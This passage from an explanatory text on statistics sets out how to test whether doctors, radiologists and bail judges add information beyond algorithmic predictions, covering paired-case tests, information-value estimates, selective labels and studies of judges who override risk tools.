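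| Pairs | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower it | p-value | Pairs not identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | none |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | none |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 | none |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 | 265 |

With 1,000 shuffles, the reported p-value cannot fall much below 0.001, so the table understates the evidence. In the run with 1,000 identical pairs, coin tosses would produce a split of at least 42 to 2 in the doctors' favour about once in 18 billion attempts.

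Yet the same doctors look poor if one simply counts correct decisions.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' accuracy was 55 percent because they admitted twice as many patients as turned out to need it. This caution hardly affects the test, which excludes pairs in which they admitted both patients. The most accurate cut-off, admitting patients who score above 7, is right 79 percent of the time, although it would send home 27 percent of those who went on to have a bad outcome. But any cut-off treats two patients with the same nine inputs alike. The doctors sometimes treated such patients differently, and when they did, they were nearly always right.

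The result does not depend on how a hospital weighs the two kinds of error. Any swap that changes the loss either adds one missed bleed and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each. The count therefore stays at 66 to 4 even if a missed bleed is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary admission.

Only 70 of the 1,808 pairs, about 4 percent of the patients, affect the result. The study is therefore strong evidence that the doctors have some extra information, but weak evidence about how much they have for a typical patient. They may also have known a good deal about the other 96 percent. If a doctor thinks one patient is in much more danger than another but admits both, the data don't show the difference. Many more pairs could have contributed if the hospital had also recorded each doctor's estimate of the risk.

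The two other versions of the test gave similar counts. When Alur and colleagues paired patients on the score alone, 71 swaps raised the loss and 5 lowered it. With exact laboratory readings, the counts were 66 and 6.

The extra information in the decisions may not come from the doctors' insight, however. The study pooled patients from three hospitals, and the nine features did not include which hospital a patient visited. If one hospital received sicker patients and also admitted patients more readily, pairs drawn from different hospitals would favour the doctors even if none of them could tell which of two patients at the same hospital was sicker. Pairing patients within each hospital would rule this out. Another concern is that admitted patients may be more likely to have a procedure that counts as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues think this is a much smaller problem here than usual,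 because specialists, not the emergency doctors, generally decide on procedures, and the data show when discharged patients return.

The test also doesn't identify the fact the doctors used, which could have been blood thinners, a pale face, something a relative said or a line in the patient's notes. But it does give a short list of cases to investigate. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes could read the charts of the 66 pairs that the doctors ranked correctly and look for a recurring difference. If it was usually blood thinners, the hospital could add them to the form.

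### Pairs that are only roughly alike

Suppose two patients differ a little on the form, so that doctors would admit the first with a probability of 60 percent and the second with a probability of 50 percent. If the doctors admitted just one of them, it was the first with probability

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The fair coin in step 3 is then the wrong comparison. If the difference on the form also makes the first patient more likely to bleed, the doctors will do better than the coin just by reading the form.

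Let ε be the largest gap between the correct swapping probability and one half in any of the L pairs. Alur and colleagues prove that an analyst who counts p-values up to a threshold t as evidence, and uses K shuffles, will wrongly find extra information with a probability of at most

t + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1).

With t = 0.05, 100 pairs, 1,000 shuffles and an ε of 0.001, this limit is about 15 percent instead of 5 percent. With an ε of 0.01, it is 68 percent, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The real risk may be far lower, since the limit describes the worst case.

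The test's false positive rate can also be as high as the formula allows. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues created 500 cases with three features. The outcome and the person's answer were each the sum of the features plus separate noise, so the person had no extra information. When the researchers forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs, the test wrongly found extra information every time. The last pairs matched leftover cases with very different features, and the case with larger features tended to have both the higher outcome and the higher answer.

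This casts doubt on the largest run with exact laboratory readings, in which some pairs were separated by more than 30 percent of the maximum possible distance. But in the run with the closest 1,000 pairs, where all the distances were very small, the doctors still did better, by 36 to 6.

An analyst can reduce false positives by keeping only the closest pairs, but then the test may miss real knowledge. In another simulation, where a person ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly, the test detected this knowledge about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80 percent of the time with 40. All of those pairs could change the loss. In the hospital data, only 44 of 1,000 identical pairs could, so a clinic that sees a few hundred patients a year could wait a long time for a clear result.

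The test works well when the pairs are closely matched and there are enough of them. Alur and colleagues tried it on their artificial expert, which had twice the model's squared error but had information the model lacked. With 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the extra information in 94 percent of simulations. When they added that information to the recorded features, the test gave a false positive in only 3 percent.

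Good matches become scarce as the number of features grows. With n cases and d continuous features, the maximum distance researchers can guarantee between paired cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many cases with one feature and 2⁹, or 512, times as many with nine. The hospital study found 1,000 identical pairs only because the score reduces each of its inputs to a few levels. X-rays have so many pixels that a hospital is unlikely ever to see two identical images.

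### Groups that no available model can split

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients to find where the doctors' judgment was most useful. They sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs, and most groups had only a handful of people. If an analyst tested each group separately at the 5 percent level, about 33 would appear significant by chance. The standard correction requires a p-value below 0.05/669, or 0.000075, and a group of five patients is too small to reach it.

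Sorting the patients by their overall score produces far fewer groups. Within most score levels, the doctors' decisions still helped predict bad outcomes, including at scores from 6 to 11 and on both sides of the recommended admission threshold. But this shows only that the doctors add information to one particular score.

Between these extremes lies the class of models that someone could realistically build. Alur and colleagues, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a group of cases indistinguishable if no model in the class can separate high outcomes from low ones within it to any useful extent. Formally, for every model f in the class,

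|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group,

where α is a small number. The patients in the group may differ in many recorded ways. None of those differences, as the available models use them, says much about who will become ill.

The next step is to divide all the cases into such groups, forming what computer scientists call a multicalibrated partition. An analyst starts with a rough prediction for every patient and groups patients with similar predictions. If some model in the class can still separate sicker patients from healthier ones within a group, the analyst uses it to improve the predictions and sorts the patients again. The process stops when no model in the class can improve the predictions much in any group. Models in this class can then learn little more from the records, so anything a person can add must appear within the final groups.

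For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the pulse is above a certain level. More than 5,000 possible patient profiles fell into seven groups. The doctors' judgments added information that none of these trees could extract. A deeper tree might capture some of it, so this claim is weaker than the ExpertTest result, which covers all functions of the nine inputs.

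### What a person adds within a group

In each group, fit the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the person's answer. If outcomes, answers and model predictions all lie between 0 and 1, Alur and colleagues prove that for every model f in the class,

(mean squared error of the line) + 4 Cov(Y, h)² ≤ (mean squared error of f) + 2α,

with everything calculated within the group.

The proof compares each forecast with a constant forecast of the group's average outcome. No model in the class has a covariance with the outcome of more than α, so none can beat the constant by more than 2α. The line based on the person's answers, h, beats it by Cov(Y, h)²/Var(h). Because h lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the improvement is at least 4 Cov(Y, h)².

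If the person's answers are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the slope of the line for that group is zero and the answers don't affect the prediction. A hospital can therefore use a doctor's judgment for some groups of patients and ignore it for others, depending on how well it has predicted outcomes in each group.

In the chest X-ray example, the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms diagnosed with a collapsed lung form one group. Because the algorithms gave them all the same answer, α is exactly zero. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not.

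| Radiologist | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Share with the condition when the radiologist said yes | Share with the condition when the radiologist said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | 79% | 49% |
| Second | 20 | 29 | 78% | 59% |
| Third | 8 | 7 | 74% | 47% |

Without a radiologist, the best estimate for each of these patients is a 72 percent chance of a collapsed lung. The first radiologist's opinion raises that to 79 percent or lowers it to 49 percent. The covariance between this radiologist's answers and the diagnoses is about 0.055, so by the theorem, the mean squared error must fall by at least 4 × 0.055², or 0.012. It actually falls by 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187.

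This is a real improvement in the probabilities but a small one in the number of correct diagnoses. The algorithms made 42 errors on these patients, while the three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. The radiologists corrected many of the algorithms' false alarms, but they introduced nearly as many new errors, or more, by missing patients who had the condition. These results don't justify replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's for 30 percent of a hospital's patients.

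Alur and colleagues checked four other conditions. They found a similar pattern for two, fluid around the lung and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but had too few cases to be confident about the other two.

The method can test people against a much larger class of models than a handful of existing algorithms. For the photographs of escape-room teams, the class contained every decision tree with up to five questions in a row. The 860 test photographs fell into three groups, and even judges who had seen no examples beforehand added information in each. But an analyst can't fully verify that no tree in such a large class could split a group further. If one could, part of the information credited to the judges would also be available from that tree.

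### Estimating what the information is worth

Guo and colleagues, whose umbrella example showed that information is valuable only if it can improve a decision, also provide a way to estimate that value from past records:

1. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the AI system's output alone, and another that predicts it from the output and the person's decision.
2. For each case, use each model's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected payoff.
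3. Score both choices against what actually happened, and average the difference.

Economists call the ideal decision-maker in step 2 a rational agent. The analyst should fit the models on some cases, score them on others, and check that events the models give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

When this method is applied to the 148 X-rays, the value of the first radiologist's opinion depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are equally bad, it is best to accept the opinion, which results in one fewer error. If a missed diagnosis is even 6 percent worse than a false alarm, it is best to treat all 148 patients as having the condition, so the opinion has no value for this decision. It could still help with a different decision, such as whom to scan again first.

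Guo and colleagues applied the method to a much larger set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The task was to detect heart trouble, as measured by two blood tests, which avoids judging radiologists by the votes of other radiologists. The researchers trained five image models and tested them on 12,229 images. The radiologists' written reports contained information that each model's predictions lacked, and vice versa. A simple program had reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain, so the full reports may have contained more information.

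Hospitals often disagree about how bad each error is, so Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation for decision thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. If one source of information is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for any decision about the same yes/no outcome. One of the five models was at least as valuable as each of the other four at every threshold tested. A hospital could use the same check to find the thresholds at which its doctors' opinions matter.

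In a second data set, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, saw an AI system's prediction, and could then revise their answers. The researchers compared each source of information with the best possible use of all the data, including seven features of the videos.

| Source | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People's first answers | about 15% |
| AI system's predictions | about 65% |
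| People's answers after seeing the predictions | about 30% |

Seeing the predictions made people's answers more informative, but those answers still contained less than half as much useful information as the predictions alone. The people and the AI system also relied on different signs. For example, people made too little use of flickering faces compared with the AI system.

### Potential and actual gains

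The available value is the most people could gain, and they often gain much less. Guo and colleagues examined four tasks from an earlier study in which 1,088 people gave an answer, received an AI system's advice and answered again. The tasks included recognising sarcasm and identifying cities. The advice reduced people's squared error by 12 to 37 percent of the estimated potential reduction. Tasks with more potential tended to show larger gains, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

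The researchers then ran an experiment to test the link. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, and then to revise the estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The models were about equally accurate on their own, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent, but the first could add more to what people already knew.

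The table shows how much each model reduced people's average error, in percentage points. Some participants also saw a standard explanation of how each feature had affected the prediction. Others saw the same explanation with highlights on the features that contributed the most information people lacked.

| What participants saw | Model with more to add | Model with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
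| Prediction and standard explanation | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, explanation and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information led to greater improvement. Their significance test does not support this for participants as a whole (p = 0.555), and without the highlights the other model did slightly better. The clear difference is in the third row, where the highlights apparently helped people see when the first model had information they lacked. Even there, the significance tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment also concerns what a model adds to people, and it did not test whether the same estimate predicts how much a firm gains from its planners.

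The ceiling depends on what the rational agent is allowed to do. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), the agent can only choose between the person's recommendation and the AI system's. If the model forecasts 100 cases of soup, the planner says 130 and the best estimate from both is 117, this agent must still choose 100 or 130. This benchmark is right for a firm whose software lets managers accept or reject an adjustment but not reduce it. A firm that can combine the two figures should use the higher ceiling, which assumes the agent can combine them too.

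Overfitting can make the ceiling look much too high. If every month in the soup firm's records is unique, a model can memorise what happened in each one and appear to predict sales perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, warn of this problem with images and text. To avoid it, they sort similar cases into a limited number of clusters, estimate the probabilities from one part of the data and measure performance on the rest. They choose the clusters that perform best on the second part, provided the results on the two parts are close. Coarser clusters reduce the risk of overfitting but may hide small differences that an expert notices.

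The estimates can also miss information that is useful only in combination, like the doctor's opinion and the AI system's flags in Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) accounts for such combinations, but only among signals in the data. If nobody had recorded which patients the AI system flagged, the doctor's opinion would appear to have no value.

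None of these methods can detect knowledge that didn't affect the recorded answer. If a planner hears about a promotion but leaves the forecast at 100, the record looks the same as if the planner had heard nothing. It helps to ask for more than a yes or no and to keep the written notes. The methods of Alur and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues both extend to free text, as long as there are enough past cases to learn which remarks go with which outcomes.

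## When an override changes or hides the outcome

All these tests need an outcome for every case, but some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. The emergency-room data were nearly complete because they showed when discharged patients came back. Criminal courts have no equivalent data for defendants who are detained. If a judge overrides a risk tool and keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the defendant can't miss a court date, so the record never shows whether detention was necessary.

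*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to define selective labels. In machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when people's earlier choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Employers have the same problem because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job.

### How a naive audit goes wrong

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 20 would miss court. One judge overrides the tool and detains 25 of them at random. Another judge, with a similar group of 100, also detains 25 but has good information about who would miss court.

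| | Follow the tool | Random judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Recorded missed court dates | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of released defendants who miss court | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Detained defendants who would have missed court (never recorded) | 0 | 5 | 15 |

An audit that counts missed court dates shows a 25 percent reduction under the random judge. The judge looks even better in an audit of the overrides alone, because none of the 25 detained defendants missed court, although 20 of them would have appeared if released.

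It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss useful overrides. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine judges who detain young defendants with gang tattoos, which the data don't record. Suppose 20 of 100 young defendants have such tattoos and 16 of these would miss court, compared with 8 of the other 80. If the judge detains all 20, 10 percent of the released young defendants will miss court. An analyst who applies that rate to the detained defendants will estimate that only 2 of them would have missed court, instead of 16, and wrongly conclude that the overrides were pointless.

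The problem is worst when decision-makers agree, the situation *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no outcomes for those defendants. Inconsistent judges are more useful to an analyst. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) makes this point about hiring, where noisy decisions treat similar applicants differently, much as an experiment would.

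Bail is simple in one respect, because we know that a detained defendant won't miss court. A medical override, however, can change the patient's outcome by an unknown amount. If Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the effect of treatment is Y(1) − Y(0), but the record contains only one of these outcomes.

Suppose a score recommends against giving a drug to 200 patients, 20 of whom would have a bleed without it. The drug halves every patient's risk of a bleed. One doctor overrides the score and gives the drug to 100 of the patients, chosen at random. Another gives it to the 100 sickest, whose risk without the drug is 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the rest.

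| | Random doctor | Informed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds among the 100 treated patients | 5 | 8 |
| Bleeds among the 100 untreated patients | 10 | 4 |
| Total bleeds | 15 | 12 |

The random doctor's overrides seem to have worked, because the treated patients did better than the others. The informed doctor's overrides seem to have done harm, even though they prevented more bleeds. Comparing overridden cases with the rest mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of how the doctor chose patients.

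Comparing results before and after adopting a tool doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state adopted a risk assessment in 2017, but they warn that such tools often arrive alongside other reforms.

### What the record can prove by itself

An auditor can calculate bounds without guessing the missing outcomes. The random judge released 75 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released missed court. If the judge had released everyone, the share who missed court would have been 15% if none of the 25 jailed defendants missed court and 40% if all of them did. The width of this range always equals the share of defendants jailed.

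Bounds like these are valid but often too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated them for 62 bail judges and could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the risk tool.

Extra assumptions or better data can narrow the range, and sometimes a minimum is enough. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

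### Judges who hear similar cases

In many courts, a rota determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records then show what happened to people the strict judges would have detained.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Their data covered 758,027 defendants with a bail decision between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and tested it on new cases. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court.

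The judges may have knowingly accepted the risk rather than misjudged it, so Kleinberg and colleagues examined which additional defendants stricter judges detained. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did and simply set a lower limit on acceptable risk, all its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third did.

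The researchers then took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and simulated detaining some of them. Every released defendant had a recorded outcome, so each simulated detention removed a known result and the researchers didn't have to estimate any outcomes. They compared three ways of choosing the extra 6.6 percent of defendants to detain.

| Who chooses the extra detentions | Fall in missed court dates |
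|---|---|
| The second group of judges | 9.9% |
| A model of the judges' own decisions | 13.4% |
| The risk model | 20.1% |

The model of the judges, like Goldberg's models of psychologists, uses only the recorded facts, so it ignores things such as a defendant's manner in court. Since it did better than the judges, whatever else influenced them was mostly noise. A model of many judges might do well simply because it averages their opinions, so the researchers also built separate models of individual judges who had at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the judges themselves.

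The method assumes that the groups of judges hear similar cases, which the researchers checked by comparing defendants within the same courthouse and period. It also assumes that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting signs of risk that aren't in the records. If they were, a model trained on the defendants they released would predict too few missed court dates among those released by stricter judges, but its predictions were about right.

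The study's best-known result needs a stronger assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk would cut missed court dates by about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 42 percent with no more missed dates. This plan would release some people the judges detained, so the researchers estimated how often those people would have missed court from the records of similar defendants who were released. Even under the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court, 58 percent of the reduction in missed dates and 44 percent of the reduction in jailing remained.

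These judges had a six-item checklist from a local non-profit organisation and never saw the researchers' model, so they weren't overriding it. The study is therefore good evidence about how judges rank defendants, but only indirect evidence about what they would do with a better tool.

### Bail judges who overrule a tool

Angelova and colleagues studied actual overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, along with facts the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

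A judge may override the tool only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To set this aside, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate.

Both rates are shares of released defendants, and misconduct means missing court or facing a new arrest before the case ends. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the comparison is with the 80 percent whom the tool scores as safest. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does has a difference of zero, however strict they are. A negative difference means the overrides improved on the tool's ranking.

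The tool would have released some people the judges detained, so researchers have to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool's decisions. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of a group see misconduct from 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 13 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line like this across all 62 judges for each of a range of cut-offs on the tool's score. The method assumes that the line continues to 100 percent and that judges are trying to prevent misconduct.

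On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool's. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 and 10 percent figures in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

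The comparison with random release is the least secure of these results. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. The fitted line implies a rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent, which means that judges detained the safer people. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. If the true figure is one standard error higher, the rate among the detained rises to about 15 percent, and the judges would look slightly worse than random. If it is two standard errors higher, the rate rises to about 21 percent, and they would look somewhat better than random.

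The finding that most judges do worse than the tool is more robust. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case and best-case bounds for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse. This range is much narrower than 0 to 98 percent because, at the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everyone.

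### Who overrides well?

If a tenth of judges improve on the tool, their past records can help a court identify them. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and compared the judge's misconduct rate with the tool's in each. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, the two differences had a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. A judge whose earlier record predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the tool's was, on average, 0.69 points above it later.

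That makes it unlikely that the variation is only luck, but it doesn't make any one judge's record reliable. The average judge in the study heard about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. With so few releases, chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is large compared with an average difference of 2.4 points. The researchers consider the estimates too imprecise to evaluate individual judges.

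A judge's experience, gender, race, political affiliation, law degree and work as a prosecutor did not predict skill to a statistically significant degree. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. But the researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would appear significant.

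How often someone overrides didn't separate good judges from bad ones, though any firm can count it. By contrast, managers who often overruled a job test ended up with worse hires in a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, as Angelova and colleagues report. The study compared managers with similar pools of applicants and measured how long their hires stayed. Applicants weren't randomly assigned to managers, so the comparison depends on how similar the pools were. A manager who struggles to fill vacancies may have to make more exceptions and may also lose staff sooner.

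Angelova and colleagues found that high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so the high-skill judges' advantage probably came from facts the tool did not use. They then modeled the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model, which means their departures from it added information. The low-skill judges did worse than the model, as the New York judges had.

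The low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whose records suggested low risk. In a survey, they gave more importance than the high-skill judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

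These contrasts are only suggestive, partly because the researchers defined "high-skill" loosely. They included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so a judge with an 80 percent chance of doing worse counted as high-skill.

Doctors seem to vary as well. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Low compliance can therefore reflect either expertise or carelessness.

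### Blocking some overrides at random

A firm that controls its own decisions can run a cleaner test by asking staff to enter overrides as usual, then carrying out a random half of them. Suppose a retailer's merchants want to change the tool's recommended stock for 200 products. The firm makes the change for 100 of them, chosen at random, and follows the tool for the rest. If the first group earns an average of £50 per product and the second £53, the overrides reduced earnings by about £3 per product. The merchants chose all 200 products, so their habit of picking unusual ones doesn't distort the comparison.

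This method measures the whole effect of the override, including any change it causes in what customers buy, so it solves the problem of the planner whose low forecast caused low sales. But the merchants must not know which changes the firm will block, or they may take less care over them. The products also have to be fairly independent. If the firm blocks extra stock of one brand of brake pads and customers buy another brand instead, the sales of both groups change.

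Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer on merchants' power to override a tool. The overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for newer products that were still growing, for which the tool had less history. This agrees with the earlier finding from a large retailer that managers' discretion helped when past data were scarce.

A court can't easily block judges' overrides at random, because it would have to detain people a judge wanted to free, or free people a judge considered dangerous. Random blocking suits decisions that do little harm when wrong and are easy to reverse.

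### Showing the recommendation at random

A less intrusive experiment leaves every decision to the person and varies only the information they see. In Philadelphia in 1981, researchers randomly gave 8 of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. The judges handled 1,920 cases in total, and those who received the guidelines made decisions that matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges had not been making the best decisions before, because judges who had been would have had no reason to change.

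That inference doesn't follow, because a recommendation can change behaviour without improving anyone's knowledge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, which describes the study's setting in Kentucky, notes that decisions changed even where the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a lenient decision is easier to defend when it matches the tool's recommendation. The Philadelphia judges may have responded to the same incentive.

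Showing recommendations in randomly chosen cases can also reveal outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose judges see a recommendation to release in 1,000 of 2,000 similar cases, chosen at random, and no recommendation in the rest.

| | No recommendation | "Release" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 600 | 700 |
| Missed court dates | 60 | 90 |

The recommendation led to 100 extra releases and 30 extra missed court dates, so the people released because of it had a 30 percent risk of missing court, compared with 10 percent for those whom judges would have released anyway. Economists call a random influence used in this way an instrument. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) applies the idea to recommendations in general. It describes each decision by what the decision-maker would do without a recommendation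 and whether they would comply with one.

The calculation assumes that no judge reacts to a "release" recommendation by detaining someone they would otherwise have freed. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. It holds if a judge ignores the tool, but not if they do the opposite of what it recommends. The calculation also assumes that the recommendation affects court attendance only through the judge's decision. This would be false if defendants behaved differently after hearing that the tool had recommended their release.

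McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment, in which no outcomes were hidden because the task was hypothetical. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With it, they outperformed both unaided people and every algorithm alone. What a person adds therefore depends partly on what the tool recommends, so the findings from an audit of overrides under one tool may not apply to its replacement.

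### Scores that were wrong by accident

A technical fault created a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. The fault gave some calls the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

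Suppose two calls both show a score of 18 out of 20, but the second should show 9. If staff investigate 70 percent of calls like the first and 50 percent of calls like the second, they must be using something other than the displayed score to tell them apart. This comparison doesn't require knowing what later happened to the children, which is an advantage here because an investigation can both prevent harm and uncover harm that would otherwise go unrecorded.

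The design assumes that the correct score is a better guide to risk than the faulty one, and that the fault didn't happen to affect calls that staff would have treated differently anyway. It also answers a narrow question, because staff could look up much of the family's history themselves and may have noticed facts that the score should have included but didn't. If so, they added information to the model's output, but not necessarily to the recorded features. This would make them a valuable safeguard against broken software, but it wouldn't show that they could improve a working tool.

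Other officials have been less alert to a change in their tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines US immigration officers, whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Their supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The change was not a random fault, and officers may have thought it reflected what the government wanted. Still, the result suggests that people may not notice when a tool's advice changes for reasons unrelated to the case.

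### Marginal cases and other aims

Several of these designs provide evidence only about cases in which someone's decision could have gone either way. In the example with 2,000 defendants, the 30 percent risk applies to the people whom judges released because of the tool's recommendation, not to those they would have detained whatever it recommended. Comparisons between strict and lenient judges have the same limitation if some defendants would be detained by every judge.

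The best overrides may be the ones judges agree on. If a defendant tells the court that he is about to flee the country, every judge will detain him, so an analyst has no disagreement to study. A study design that relies on disagreement between judges can therefore miss the clearest broken-leg cases and understate how useful judges are. This objection is strongest for rare and obvious dangers, and weaker where some judges release nearly everyone, as they did at the lower risk scores in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

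The other objection is that judges may have aims besides reducing missed court dates, and the tool's designers may not have recorded them. Both studies focus on bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow aim, and both also test other outcomes. In New York, following a model trained only to predict missed court dates would also have reduced new arrests by 11 percent and arrests for violent crime by 15 percent at the same release rate. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

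These checks make it unlikely that judges were trading more missed court dates for less violence, but they don't rule out aims unrelated to misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Because the shift was so brief, it presumably didn't come from anything the judges had learned.

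The same objection is much stronger in sentencing, where the law allows several aims. The blog Summary, Judgment describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of Virginia judges who received risk scores. The judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk of reoffending would suggest. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the judges had goals besides predicting reoffending. An audit that scored those sentences only against later crimes would count this leniency as a failure to predict.

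## How to use what an audit finds

When an audit shows that people's adjustments contain information, the firm still has to decide how to collect it and how much weight to give it. Usually a person sees the model's output and types a new figure over it. This combines noticing something the model lacks with working out how far it should move the forecast.

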